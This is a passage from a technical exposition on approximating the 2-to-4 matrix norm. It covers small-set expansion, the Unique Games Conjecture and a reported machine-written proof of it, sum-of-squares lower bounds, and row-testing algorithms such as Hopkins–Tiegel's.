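Suppose for simplicity that f has the same height h everywhere on U and is negligible elsewhere. Then the average value of g at the end of a random step from U is h. If U expands so well that these steps spread evenly over K|U| vertices, g must be large in many more places than f. Barak and colleagues show that the average of g² is at least h²/4 on some set of K|U| vertices. The average of g⁴ on this set is therefore at least h⁴/16, so over the whole graph the average of g⁴ is at least K/16 times that of f⁴. The 2-norm of g is at most 1/λ times that of f, so the fourth power of the ratio of 4-norm to 2-norm is at least Kλ⁴/16 times as large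 for g as for f. If K is above 16/λ⁴ (256 when λ = 1/2), g is spikier than f, which contradicts the choice of f as the spikiest vector.

Random steps from U must therefore land on the same vertices fairly often. U may still have no internal edges. For instance, all its edges could lead to another small set T whose edges all lead back to U, in which case U and T together have expansion 0. To handle the general case, Steurer proved a version of Cheeger's inequality for small sets. It shows that some small set has roughly a 1/K² fraction of its edges inside it. Since K is about 1/λ⁴, this fraction is about λ⁸, which gives the λ⁸ in the theorem.

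The height of f usually varies across U, so the full proof sorts U into layers whose heights differ by factors of 100 and applies the argument to each layer. It discards some layers so that the places where g must be large overlap very little.

### What the SSEH implies for the norm

The two directions do not immediately combine, because their bounds overlap widely. A non-expanding set of measure 1/10,000 makes the norm at least 6.3, while expansion of all sets up to that measure only guarantees a norm below 200, so a norm of 50 is compatible with either kind of graph.

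The overlap disappears if the small-set expanders also expand at a larger scale. Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani (2010), in *Reductions Between Expansion Problems*, supply what is needed. By their results, as Barak and colleagues apply them, an algorithm refutes the SSEH if, for sufficiently small δ, it can distinguish

- graphs in which some set of measure at most δ has expansion below 0.1, from
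- graphs in which, for every δ′ of at least δ, all sets of measure at most δ′ keep less than a fraction (δ′)^b of their edges inside, where b is a positive constant.

We fix λ = 1/2 and choose a measure δ₀ small enough that δ₀^b is below cλ⁸. The norm of P is then at most 2/√δ₀ for the expanding graphs, however small δ is, and at least 0.63/δ^(1/4) for the graphs with a non-expanding set. The lower bound grows without limit as δ shrinks, so an algorithm that approximates the norm within a factor of γ can distinguish the two kinds of graph once δ is below a constant times 1/γ⁴.

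The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but if δ₀ were 0.01, the norm for expanding graphs would be at most 20. An algorithm that approximates the norm within a factor of 2 could then detect a non-expanding set of measure below about one in 16 million. With a factor of 4, the set would have to be 16 times smaller.

If the SSEH is true, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor unless P = NP, because the hypothesis must hold for arbitrarily small sets. Barak and colleagues derive this with a cruder choice of parameters, letting the scale of expansion shrink along with δ. With their numbers, approximating the norm within a factor of 2 would detect only sets of measure below about 10⁻³², but the conclusion is the same.

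Unlike the reduction from 3-SAT, this argument would give ordinary NP-hardness with matrices of polynomial size, so it would also be evidence against quasi-polynomial algorithms. Products of copies of a matrix also give larger factors. If a matrix with n rows has a gap of 2, the product of (log n)^k copies has a gap of 2^((log n)^k) and n′ rows, where log n′ = (log n)^(k+1). The gap is therefore 2^((log n′)^(k/(k+1))). The exponent k/(k+1) can be arbitrarily close to 1, whereas the corresponding exponent in the reduction from 3-SAT had to stay below 1/2. Writing down the products takes quasi-polynomial time, so this extension assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm.

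The additive algorithm from the first section does not refute the SSEH. For a projector in expectation norms, the algorithm's error unit σ²r² is at least the dimension of the top eigenspace, while the fourth power of its 2-to-4 norm may be a small constant. Barak and colleagues note that the algorithm therefore gives no new results for small-set expansion.

### Other output norms

Barak and colleagues state their theorem for the 2-to-q norm, where q is any even integer of at least 4. If the norm of P is at most ε/δ^((q−2)/(2q)), then every set of measure at most δ has expansion of at least 1 − λ − ε². Conversely, if every such set has expansion above 1 − c₁λ^(2q)/2^(c₂q), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, then the norm is at most 2/√δ. The expansion required for the converse gets closer to 1 as q grows.

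The hardness result also extends to every fixed q above 2. By Hölder's inequality, a non-expanding set of measure δ still makes the 2-to-q norm at least a constant times 1/δ^((q−2)/(2q)). For small-set expanders, one can bound the norm for the next even integer above q, because the expectation q-norm of a vector never decreases as q increases. For example, an upper bound on the 2-to-4 norm is also an upper bound on the 2-to-3 norm.

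A norm factor of γ can detect sets of measure about 1/γ^(2q/(q−2)), which is 1/γ⁶ for q = 3, 1/γ⁴ for q = 4 and 1/γ³ for q = 6. At q = 2.1 the exponent is 42, so the same factor provides much less information about small sets when q is close to 2. At q = 2 the norm provides no information about them, because it is 1 for every nonzero projector.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The SSEH is closely related to a better-known conjecture about unique games that Subhash Khot made in 2002. A unique game consists of a graph, a set of R labels and a rule for each edge. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines the rule as a bijection, so each label at one end of an edge is compatible with exactly one label at the other end. The aim is to label the vertices so that as many edges as possible have compatible labels.

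It is easy to check whether some labelling satisfies every edge, because the label of one vertex determines the labels of all the vertices connected to it. This leaves only R possibilities to try in each connected part of the graph. This method fails if even a few edges must be violated, because one wrong step changes all the labels after it. The Unique Games Conjecture (UGC) states that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies nearly all the edges from games in which every labelling satisfies only a tiny fraction of them.

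OpenAI published a proof of the UGC on October 6, 2026, in a release of 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the proof gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games with a fixed number of labels. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the edges if the formula is satisfiable, and no labelling satisfies more than a fraction δ if it is not. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof among the results formalized in Lean.

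Reductions of this kind usually replace each label by a codeword and compare entries of the codeword before and after adding random noise. The noise must rarely change the entries of a correct codeword, or a satisfiable formula would not give a nearly satisfiable game. It must also expose anything far from a correct codeword. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, identifies the main new device as a "latent alphabet gadget", in which a nonlinear rule extracts each label from a much larger hidden space. Noise in the hidden space rarely changes the label the correct rule extracts, but it exposes linear rules of sufficiently high rank. The proof can therefore use an existing theorem about such tests unchanged. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whose first reactions appear in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, described the code as completely new and its construction as recursive.

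The release also contains direct proofs of several results that had depended on the UGC. For example, it is NP-hard to approximate Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge, within any fixed factor below 2. By contrast, the hardness of approximating the 2-to-4 norm was known to follow from the SSEH and not from the UGC.

### Why the UGC does not imply hardness for the norm

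Raghavendra and Steurer proved that the SSEH implies the UGC. Barak and colleagues knew of no reduction in the other direction. The natural attempt turns a unique game into a graph whose vertices are pairs of a game vertex and a label. It joins two pairs if the game has an edge between their vertices and the labels are compatible. A labelling picks one pair for each game vertex, so it corresponds to a set of measure 1/R, where R is the number of labels. The expansion of this set is the fraction of edges that the labelling violates.

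For a game with a million vertices and 100 labels, the new graph has 100 million vertices, one for each pair of a vertex and a label. A labelling that satisfies 99% of the edges becomes a set of a million pairs with expansion 0.01. But suppose the game's own graph contains a cluster of 10,000 vertices with few edges leading out. These vertices, paired with all 100 labels, also form a set of a million pairs with low expansion, whatever the rules on the edges are. The new graph then has a small non-expanding set even if every labelling of the game satisfies few edges.

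So the attempt can work only if the game's graph has no such clusters. Raghavendra and colleagues proved that the SSEH is equivalent to the UGC restricted to games that meet a fairly mild condition on the expansion of small sets. OpenAI's theorem would imply the SSEH if its reduction produced games that meet this condition, or if someone could convert its games into ones that do. No expansion condition appears in the abstract of the proof.

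The SSEH still appears to be open. Two papers from November 2026 assume it to prove hardness for other problems. One is the spanning tree interdiction paper that supplied the definition above. The other, *Flows in High Degree Places*, shows that under the SSEH it is NP-hard to approximate the congestion of spanning trees within any constant factor.

The closest item in OpenAI's release is a family of results entitled "Uniform sparsest cut: hardness and semidefinite gaps". The sparsest cut problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two parts with few edges between them relative to their sizes. Hardness for this problem does not by itself prove the SSEH, because the best cut may divide the graph into two large parts. For example, a graph made of two separate 500-vertex cliques has a cut that no edges cross, but all its small sets expand well.

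The proof of the UGC makes the SSEH somewhat more likely, because the SSEH would have been false if the UGC had turned out to be false. Barak and colleagues also thought the two conjectures were probably equivalent, since every algorithm and every limit on algorithms known at the time applied to both. But isolated clusters are an obstacle to a reduction, and unique games may be hard only when their graphs contain such clusters.

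### The three scenarios

Barak and colleagues ended with three possibilities for the complexity of approximating the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor. In all three, unique games and small-set expansion were about equally hard. The UGC is now a theorem, so any remaining version must treat unique games as NP-hard and may have to treat small-set expansion separately. The table assumes that NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithms.

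| Original scenario | Excluded by the proof of the UGC | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The norm problem and small-set expansion take quasi-polynomial time, and the UGC is essentially false | The falsity of the UGC | Both problems take quasi-polynomial time, although unique games are NP-hard |
| The norm problem and small-set expansion are both NP-hard, and the UGC is true | Nothing | The whole scenario |
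| Small-set expansion and unique games are much easier than the norm problem, and perhaps take only polynomial time | Polynomial or quasi-polynomial algorithms for unique games | Small-set expansion is easy, while the norm problem and unique games are hard |

Barak and colleagues saw quasi-polynomial algorithms for the norm problem as a possible route to refuting the UGC. Today, such an algorithm would instead show that the SSEH is false while the UGC is true, and therefore that the two conjectures are not equivalent.

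If small-set expansion is easy and the norm problem is hard, the matrices that come from graphs would have to be easier to handle than general ones. Barak and colleagues considered this plausible, because these matrices look quite different from the ones that the reduction from 3-SAT produces. A fast algorithm could then exploit the structure of a graph's top eigenspace but not work on general matrices.

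The case for NP-hardness of both problems is stronger than it was before October 2026, but it is still indirect. There is a reduction from 3-SAT to the norm problem, though it produces a very large matrix, and there is now a polynomial-size reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. Small-set expansion appears to have neither kind of reduction. A polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to games that satisfy the expansion condition would prove the SSEH, and therefore that approximating the 2-to-4 norm within every constant factor is NP-hard.

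## Limits of sum-of-squares certificates that need no unproved assumption

Every hardness result so far depends on an open conjecture, even if it is only P ≠ NP. Ghosh describes a kind of result that needs no conjecture, which shows that every algorithm in a large family fails on certain inputs. Harrow, Natarajan and Wu (2016), in *Limitations of semidefinite programs for separable states and entangled games*, proved such a result for the 2-to-4 norm and the family of sum-of-squares (SoS) certificates, which get stronger but take more computation as the number of rounds increases. These certificates need at least log d / polylog(log d) rounds to approximate the norm of a matrix with d columns within a constant factor.

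### The eigenvalue bound

Let x⊗x be the list of all d² products xⱼxₖ. It has length 1 whenever x does. A quartic form in x is a quadratic form in these products, and for the norm problem it is

f(x) = Σ (aᵢ·x)⁴ = (x⊗x)ᵀ B (x⊗x), where B = Σ (aᵢ⊗aᵢ)(aᵢ⊗aᵢ)ᵀ.

As before, the top eigenvalue of B is an upper bound on the maximum of f, because it is the maximum of yᵀBy over all unit vectors y, including those of the form x⊗x.

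For the four-row matrix from the first section, the products x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, so we can merge them into one coordinate. Let u₁ = x₁², u₂ = √2·x₁x₂ and u₃ = x₂². This vector still has length 1 on the circle, and B gives

f = 1.5u₁² + u₂² + 1.5u₃² + u₁u₃.

The eigenvalues of this quadratic form are 2, 1 and 1, so the bound is still 2, while the true maximum is 1.5. The eigenvector for 2 is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which is the scaled identity matrix in the new coordinates. No x produces this eigenvector, because x₁² and x₂² would both have to be 1/√2 while x₁x₂ was 0.

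The error can be much larger in high dimensions, but Hopkins and Tiegel show that the top eigenvalue is never more than d times the true maximum. To see why, take a symmetric d-by-d table Z of length 1, with eigenvalues λᵣ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors vᵣ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(aᵢᵀZaᵢ)² = (Σ λᵣ(aᵢ·vᵣ)²)² ≤ (Σ λᵣ²) · Σ (aᵢ·vᵣ)⁴ = Σ (aᵢ·vᵣ)⁴.

Summing over the rows aᵢ gives f(v₁) + … + f(v_d), which is at most d times the maximum of f. Hopkins and Tiegel also show that an error factor of order d occurs for random Gaussian rows, again because of the identity matrix. For evenly spread unit rows, the factor is the (d+2)/3 from the first section.

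### Choosing a better matrix

The bound improves if we use the fact that the products are related. In the example, u₂² = 2u₁u₃, so we can replace u₁u₃ by ½u₂² without changing f:

f = 1.5u₁² + 1.5u₂² + 1.5u₃².

All three eigenvalues are now 1.5, and the bound is exact. The same change works for evenly spread rows in any dimension, because a form that equals c on the whole sphere is c times the squared length of x⊗x.

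In general, many matrices represent the same quartic form. For instance, x₁x₂x₃x₄ equals (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄), (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄) and (x₁x₄)(x₂x₃). The degree-four SoS bound is the smallest top eigenvalue among all the matrices that represent f. A semidefinite program, which optimizes over matrices subject to conditions on their eigenvalues, computes this bound to any desired precision in polynomial time. If the bound is c, then c‖x‖⁴ − f(x) is a quadratic form in the products xᵢxⱼ with no negative eigenvalues, and therefore a sum of squares of quadratic polynomials. This proves that f is at most c on the unit sphere.

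Hilbert proved in 1888 that every quartic form in at most three variables that is never negative is a sum of squares. The degree-four bound is therefore exact for matrices with up to three columns. It can fail with four, as an example by Choi and Lam shows:

q(x) = x₁⁴ + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₄² + x₄²x₂² − 4x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The first four terms of q average at least |x₁x₂x₃x₄|, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, so q is never negative. Suppose q were a sum of squares of quadratic polynomials. None of them could contain x₂², x₃² or x₄², because q has no fourth powers of those variables. Then none could contain x₁x₂, x₁x₃ or x₁x₄, because q has no terms such as x₁²x₂². That leaves x₁², x₂x₃, x₃x₄ and x₄x₂. No two of these multiply to x₁x₂x₃x₄, which does appear in q, so q is not a sum of squares.

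For large enough c, the form c‖x‖⁴ − q is a sum of fourth powers, so it comes from a matrix. Its maximum on the sphere is c, reached when all four coordinates are 1/2. No degree-four certificate proves this bound, but the error is small. For quartic forms with non-negative coefficients, which need not come from a matrix, Ghosh proves that a related relaxation can exceed the true maximum by a factor of about d^(1/6).

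### Higher degrees

A certificate of degree D is an identity

c − f(x) = (a sum of squares) + (‖x‖² − 1)·g(x)

in which every term has degree at most D. The last term is zero on the sphere, so the identity proves that f is at most c there. Raising D allows more polynomials, so the best bound can only improve, and it converges to the true maximum.

Papers count rounds differently, but r rounds always means a degree D proportional to r. The semidefinite program has size d^(O(r)), because its matrices have a row for every product of D/2 coordinates. With d = 100, merging equal products leaves 5,050 rows at degree four, 171,700 at degree six and more than 4.4 million at degree eight. A fixed number of rounds takes polynomial time. Harrow and colleagues note that about d rounds take time comparable to exhaustive search.

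### Pseudo-expectations

To show that no certificate of degree D proves a given bound, one constructs a pseudo-expectation. This is a rule Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most D, as if it were the polynomial's average over some random point on the sphere. It must satisfy four conditions:

- Ẽ is linear.
- Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[h²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial h of degree at most D/2.
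- Ẽ[(‖x‖² − 1)g] = 0 for every g of degree at most D − 2.

Averages over an actual random point satisfy all four conditions, but so do some rules that no random point could produce. Barak and colleagues call the x in such a rule "fictitious random variables".

Applying Ẽ to both sides of a degree-D certificate gives Ẽ[f] ≤ c. So a pseudo-expectation Ẽ rules out every degree-D certificate for a bound smaller than Ẽ[f]. By duality, the best bound that degree-D certificates can prove equals the largest possible Ẽ[f].

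For the form q above, one can write down a pseudo-expectation of degree four explicitly. It assigns the following values, all divided by 169:

| Product | Value × 169 |
|---|---|
| x₁⁴ | 1 |
| x₂⁴, x₃⁴, x₄⁴ | 46 each |
| x₁²x₂², x₁²x₃², x₁²x₄² | 4 each |
| x₂²x₃², x₃²x₄², x₄²x₂² | 1 each |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 |
| All other products of degree four | 0 |

The value assigned to ‖x‖⁴ is (1 + 3·46 + 2·15)/169 = 1, as it should be, and an eigenvalue computation confirms that every square is assigned a non-negative value. But q is assigned (1 + 3 − 8)/169 = −4/169, which cannot be a real average of q because q is never negative. The best degree-four bound for c‖x‖⁴ − q is therefore at least c + 4/169.

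### Equations that defeat low-degree certificates

For the norm, Harrow and colleagues start from a pseudo-expectation for a problem called 3XOR. Its variables s₁, …, s_N are each +1 or −1, and each equation fixes the product of three of them. The following four equations contradict one another:

s₁s₂s₃ = 1, s₁s₄s₅ = 1, s₂s₄s₆ = 1, s₃s₅s₆ = −1.

Each variable appears twice, so the product of the left-hand sides is 1, while the product of the right-hand sides is −1.

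Dima Grigoriev proved that there are systems of O(N) equations in N variables in which no assignment satisfies more than, say, 51% of the equations, but a pseudo-expectation of degree proportional to N satisfies all of them exactly. Its values come from multiplying equations together, keeping only results with few variables. If this fixes a product of variables as +1 or −1, the pseudo-expectation assigns the product that value; otherwise it assigns 0. Deriving a contradiction in these systems requires an intermediate product of at least a constant fraction of the N variables. Its degree is too high for the pseudo-expectation to assign it a value, so no inconsistency appears.

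### From the equations to a matrix

We next carry this pseudo-expectation through the reduction to quantum proofs described earlier. Suppose a step of the reduction converts each solution s of one problem into a solution y(s) of the next, and every coordinate of y is a polynomial of degree at most k in s. We can then define the new pseudo-expectation of each polynomial h(y) as the old pseudo-expectation of h(y(s)). Substituting y(s) into a square gives another square, so the conditions still hold, and the available degree falls only by a factor of k.

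The original reduction used the PCP theorem to make the formula robust, and the polynomials for that step have high degree. Harrow and colleagues could leave the step out, because every assignment to Grigoriev's systems already violates nearly half the equations. They convert each equation into clauses that require exactly two of four variables to be true (+1). For sᵢsⱼsₖ = 1, they add three new variables y₁, y₂, y₃ and a shared variable z that stands for +1, and impose this requirement on

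(sᵢ, y₂, y₃, z), (sⱼ, y₁, y₃, z) and (sₖ, y₁, y₂, z).

If the equation holds, some choice of the y's satisfies all three clauses. For example, if sᵢ = sⱼ = sₖ = 1, setting every y to −1 works. Conversely, if all three clauses hold, the product of their twelve entries is 1. Each y appears twice in that product, so sᵢsⱼsₖz = 1 and the equation holds. Since z appears in every clause, a further step replaces it with many copies and adds clauses that force the copies to be equal. The system now has R variables, with R proportional to N, and each new variable depends on at most three of the old ones.

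An honest quantum proof has the coordinates sᵢ/√R, and each of the two packages contains √R · polylog R copies of it. The entries of the packages' joint state are therefore products of the variables. Harrow and colleagues replace each product by its pseudo-expectation. The result is a legitimate quantum state, because the condition on squares prevents negative eigenvalues. It passes every test in the protocol with certainty:

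- The swap tests accept because exchanging copies leaves the state unchanged.
- The pairing test rejects with a probability proportional to the pseudo-expectation of (sᵢ + sⱼ)²(sᵢ − sⱼ)² times another polynomial. The first factor equals (sᵢ² − sⱼ²)², and the pseudo-expectation treats sᵢ² and sⱼ² as 1, so the probability is zero.
- In the clause test, every term for a rejection contains the sum of a clause's four variables. This sum is zero when exactly two are true, and the pseudo-expectation treats every clause as satisfied.

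These tests involve polynomials of degree about √R, and the limit is proportional to R, so the SoS bound on the acceptance probability is 1. But the state is entangled, and the protocol accepts unentangled proofs with probability at most any chosen constant, because no assignment comes close to satisfying all the clauses. The lift from acceptance probabilities to the 2-to-4 norm uses polynomials of constant degree, so the gap carries over to the norm.

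Counting degrees shows that SoS needs log d / polylog(log d) rounds, where d is the number of columns in the matrix. Each coordinate of a package is a product of √R · polylog R variables, so a degree proportional to R is enough for √R / polylog R rounds. Since d = exp(√R · polylog R), √R equals log d up to powers of log log d.

Running this many rounds takes quasi-polynomial time, d^(log d / polylog(log d)). The reduction from 3-SAT rules out constant-factor approximation algorithms up to about the same running time, but only under an assumption about 3-SAT. The SoS result needs no such assumption because it rests only on Grigoriev's theorem and the proved properties of the quantum protocol.

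The SoS lower bound is probably far from tight. The best general upper bound, by Jeronimo and colleagues, is about √n rounds for projectors with n rows. The upper and lower bounds match only at much higher precision, in the best separable state problem for m-by-m tables. Harrow and colleagues show that distinguishing a value of 1 from one below 1 by roughly 1/m requires about m rounds, and Jeronimo and colleagues show that about m rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Jeronimo and colleagues derived the optimality of their method from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but for SoS, Harrow and colleagues' earlier theorem proves it without that assumption.

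### Rounds and approximation factors

Cruder approximations need fewer rounds, but Hopkins and Tiegel observe that, for large p, approximating the norm within a factor of d^(1/p) still requires at least p / polylog p rounds. They take products of copies of a matrix with a constant gap, using the theorem from *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* that norms multiply under this product.

Suppose the starting matrix has k columns, a true norm of at most 1 and an SoS bound of at least 2. The product of ℓ copies has d = k^ℓ columns and a true norm still at most 1. A pseudo-expectation over ℓ independent fictitious vectors, one for each copy, gives an SoS bound of at least 2^ℓ. The gap is at least 2^ℓ = d^(1/p), where p = log₂ k. The required number of rounds is the same as for the starting matrix, log k / polylog(log k) = p / polylog p.

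Increasing ℓ makes the matrix larger without reducing the degree of the pseudo-expectation. But in the reduction from 3-SAT, a larger matrix allows the norm algorithm more time, which weakens the conclusion. The SoS bound therefore applies to cruder approximations than the conditional result. The following table omits constants and logarithmic factors in the number of rounds.

| Norm factor | Rounds that SoS needs | Running times excluded for every algorithm, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true |
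|---|---|---|
| Constant | log d | n^((log n)^δ) for δ below 1 |
| exp((log d)^(1/4)) | (log d)^(3/4) | n^((log n)^δ) for δ below 1/2 |
| exp((log d)^(1/2)) | (log d)^(1/2) | None |
| d^(1/100) | 100 | None |

With any fixed number of rounds, the factor must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of d. But for each ε > 0, the bound doesn't rule out a polynomial-time SoS algorithm with factor d^ε, because the required number of rounds depends only on ε. The main question Hopkins and Tiegel leave open is whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves this. The bound also gives little information about small cases. For a matrix with a million columns, log₂ d is only about 20, and the theorem divides this by an unspecified power of log log d.

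### Algorithms and matrices that the bound does not cover

SoS's failure on these matrices does not show that they are hard for every algorithm. Harrow and colleagues point out that SoS fails on systems of XOR equations even though these are easy to solve. Gaussian elimination (adding equations together to eliminate variables one at a time) quickly determines whether a solution exists. An algorithm that could recover the equations from a matrix could therefore determine whether the matrix came from a solvable system or from one of Grigoriev's. The reduction from 3-SAT doesn't have this weakness, since no comparably fast algorithm is known for 3-SAT.

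Ghosh notes that relaxations of this kind capture most known efficient algorithms, so their failure is a useful warning for anyone designing a new one. Gaussian elimination is a rare exception. But a somewhat stronger method can succeed where a weaker one fails. Barak and colleagues showed that eight rounds of SoS solve unique games instances on which weaker semidefinite programs need a growing number of rounds.

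Some limits also apply to semidefinite programs outside the SoS family. They concern programs for the best separable state problem in which only the objective depends on the measurement, while the constraints are the same for every measurement of a given size. For systems of dimension m, Harrow and colleagues prove that such a program must have size at least m^(log m / polylog(log m)) to achieve an additive error of about 1/m². *Semidefinite extension complexity of the separable set, with applications to approximate disentanglers* raises this lower bound to exponential in a power of m, with proofs in Lean. For a small fixed error a, its lower bound is only polynomial in m, with an exponent that grows as a^(−1/3), so programs of polynomial size may still achieve constant error. The theorem also does not cover programs whose constraints depend on the measurement, as they do in the SoS algorithm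 of Jeronimo and colleagues for separable states.

These are all worst-case results. Harrow and colleagues construct particular entangled states that low levels of SoS cannot distinguish from separable ones. They believe that random states that those levels accept would be about as far from separable, but have not proved it. For many random matrices, by contrast, degree-four certificates bound the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor.

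## What polynomial-time and slower algorithms achieve

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor. The best known one, published by Hopkins and Tiegel in May 2026, has a norm factor of d^(1/8). For a matrix with 4,096 columns, that is 2.83, which leaves the maximum of the quartic form uncertain by a factor of 64. The flattened eigenvalue from the previous section has a norm factor of d^(1/4), which is 8 for the same matrix and leaves the maximum uncertain by a factor of 4,096.

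All the algorithms that improve on the flattened eigenvalue use a short list of test vectors. They scale each vector x to length 1, compute the 4-norm of Ax, and record the largest result, B. The 2-to-4 norm of A is then at least B, and at most B times a factor that depends on the list.

### Two test vectors, then every row

Daureen Steinberg's interpolation method (2005) needs only two test vectors: the top singular vector, which A stretches by a factor of σ, and the longest row of A, which has length r.

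- If x is the longest row scaled to length 1, the corresponding entry of Ax is r, so B ≥ r.
- If x is the top singular vector, Ax has Euclidean length σ. Its 4-norm is smallest when that length is spread evenly over the n entries, so B ≥ σ/n^(1/4).

The first section showed that the quartic form's maximum is at most σ²r². The two inequalities imply that σ²r² is at most √n·B⁴, so the norm is at most n^(1/8)·B.

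Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the matrix p→q norm*, lower the factor to 2^(1/3)·n^(1/12) by testing every row as well as the singular vector. Let w be a unit vector that achieves the norm N, and choose a threshold λ between 0 and 1.

1. Suppose that |aᵢ·w| ≤ λr for every row. Then each (aᵢ·w)⁴ is at most λ²r²(aᵢ·w)², so N⁴ is at most λ²r²σ². This improves Steinberg's bound by a factor of λ², and gives N ≤ √λ·n^(1/8)·B.
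2. Suppose instead that |aₖ·w| > λr for some row aₖ. Then w has a component of length c > λ along that row, and the rest of w has length √(1−c²), which is at most 1 − c²/2. By the triangle inequality, N ≤ cB + (1 − c²/2)N. Rearranging gives N ≤ 2B/c, which is less than 2B/λ.

The two bounds are equal when λ = 2^(2/3)·n^(−1/12), where both are 2^(1/3)·n^(1/12)·B. The factor multiplying B is 3.98 for a matrix with a million rows and 7.09 for one with a billion rows.

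The exponent 1/12 is the best possible for this list. Guth and colleagues show this with matrices in which many rows share a weak common direction. In a variant of their example with 4,096 rows, every row has length 1 and a first coordinate of 1/8. In 256 of the rows, the second coordinate is 1/2 or −1/2, half with each sign. Each row's only other nonzero entry is in a coordinate where all other rows are zero. If x is the unit vector along the second axis, Ax has 256 entries of size 1/2, so the norm is at least 2. But the top singular vector gives only about 1.01 and the best row about 1.19. No single row points clearly along the second axis, and the singular vector follows the first axis, where more rows contribute.

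Matrices from applications are often easier than the worst case. Guth and colleagues ran the method on the adjacency matrices of 13 graphs from applications, the largest with about 540,000 vertices. When they used the singular vector's measured 4-norm instead of the worst-case inequality, the guaranteed factors were between 1.33 and 2.60. They also suggest starting a local search from the best vector on the list, which can raise the lower bound on the norm while the upper bound from the list stays valid.

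### Reducing the number of rows

These factors depend on n, which may be far larger than d. But a quartic form in d variables has only about d⁴/24 coefficients, so a matrix with a huge number of rows is highly redundant. Hopkins and Tiegel describe two known ways to remove this redundancy. One samples about d² log d rows at random, with probabilities called Lewis weights that favour the rows that matter most to the 4-norm. The other is deterministic and leaves a constant multiple of d² rows.

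The deterministic method starts from the flattened quadratic form of the previous section, which is a sum with one term per row. Once equal products are merged, the form acts on a space of d(d+1)/2 dimensions. Batson, Spielman and Srivastava proved that a weighted sum of only a few of these terms per dimension approximates the full sum to within a constant factor on every vector, including x⊗x. Keeping only the corresponding rows and multiplying each by the fourth root of its weight therefore gives a shorter matrix whose output has the same 4-norm, up to a constant factor, for every x.

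With n reduced to about d², Steinberg's factor becomes d^(1/4), no better than the flattened eigenvalue, and the factor of Guth and colleagues becomes d^(1/6). The second method needs the reduction. Hopkins and Tiegel construct matrices with about d³ rows for which the unreduced list misses the norm by a factor of about d^(1/4). One row in every d has a component of size √d along a hidden direction, plus random noise of length d^(3/4). For d = 4,096, the component is 64 and the row's length is about 516, so the row is only weakly correlated with the direction. The second moment along the hidden direction is 64²/4,096 = 1, which is ordinary, so the top singular vector is not aligned with it. The average fourth power along the hidden direction is 64⁴/4,096 = 4,096, while every vector on the list gives only a constant.

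### The Hopkins–Tiegel algorithm

Hopkins and Tiegel add better vectors to the list. They start from the fourth-moment tensor Σ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ, which has four slots for vectors. Putting x in all four gives the quartic form f(x), while leaving all four empty and flattening the tensor gives the matrix from the previous section. The new idea is to fill two slots and leave two empty, which is called a partial contraction. The result is the d-by-d matrix

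M_x = Σ (aᵢ·x)² aᵢaᵢᵀ.

This weights each row by how strongly x points along it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest eigenvalue that M_x has for any unit vector x is exactly N⁴, so this family of matrices contains the answer. But there are infinitely many x to try. The algorithm computes M_x only where x is one of the rows, and combines the results:

1. For each row aᵢ, form Mᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)² aⱼaⱼᵀ, which is M_x at x = aᵢ. Compute its top eigenvalue μᵢ and a unit eigenvector uᵢ.
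2. Form the matrix M̃ = Σ μᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ. Compute its top eigenvalue K and a unit eigenvector u.
3. Make a list of the d coordinate vectors, the n rows scaled to length 1, the n eigenvectors uᵢ, and u.
4. Compute ‖Ax‖₄ for every x on the list, and let B be the largest value.

The norm is then between B and d^(1/8)·B. The running time is O(n²d² + nd³), and step 1 takes most of it. If we ignore constants, the algorithm needs about 5 × 10²¹ operations for d = 4,096 and n = d², which would take about 80 minutes on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. Hopkins and Tiegel did not try to optimize the running time.

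### Where the factor comes from

The proof first shows that N⁸ ≤ K. The value f(x) equals xᵀM_x x, so it is at most the Frobenius norm of M_x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Unlike the top eigenvalue, the squared Frobenius norm is a polynomial in x:

‖M_x‖_F² = Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ·x)²(aⱼ·x)²(aᵢ·aⱼ)² = Σᵢ (aᵢ·x)² · xᵀMᵢx.

Each xᵀMᵢx is at most μᵢ, so the sum is at most Σ μᵢ(aᵢ·x)². This equals xᵀM̃x, which is at most K. So f(x)² ≤ K for every unit vector x.

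The second half shows that K ≤ d·B⁸, by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to vectors on the list:

- μᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)²(aⱼ·uᵢ)² is at most ‖Aaᵢ‖₄² · ‖Auᵢ‖₄², which is at most B⁴‖aᵢ‖².
- K = Σ μᵢ(aᵢ·u)² is therefore at most B⁴ · Σ ‖aᵢ‖²(aᵢ·u)², which is at most B⁶ · (Σ ‖aᵢ‖⁴)^(1/2).
- Σ ‖aᵢ‖⁴ expands into d² sums, one for each pair of coordinates. Each is at most B⁴ because the coordinate vectors are on the list, so the total is at most d²B⁴.

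Together these give K ≤ B⁶ · dB² = dB⁸, so N ≤ d^(1/8)·B. Only the last step uses the dimension, so the bound is better for matrices whose rows are short compared with B.

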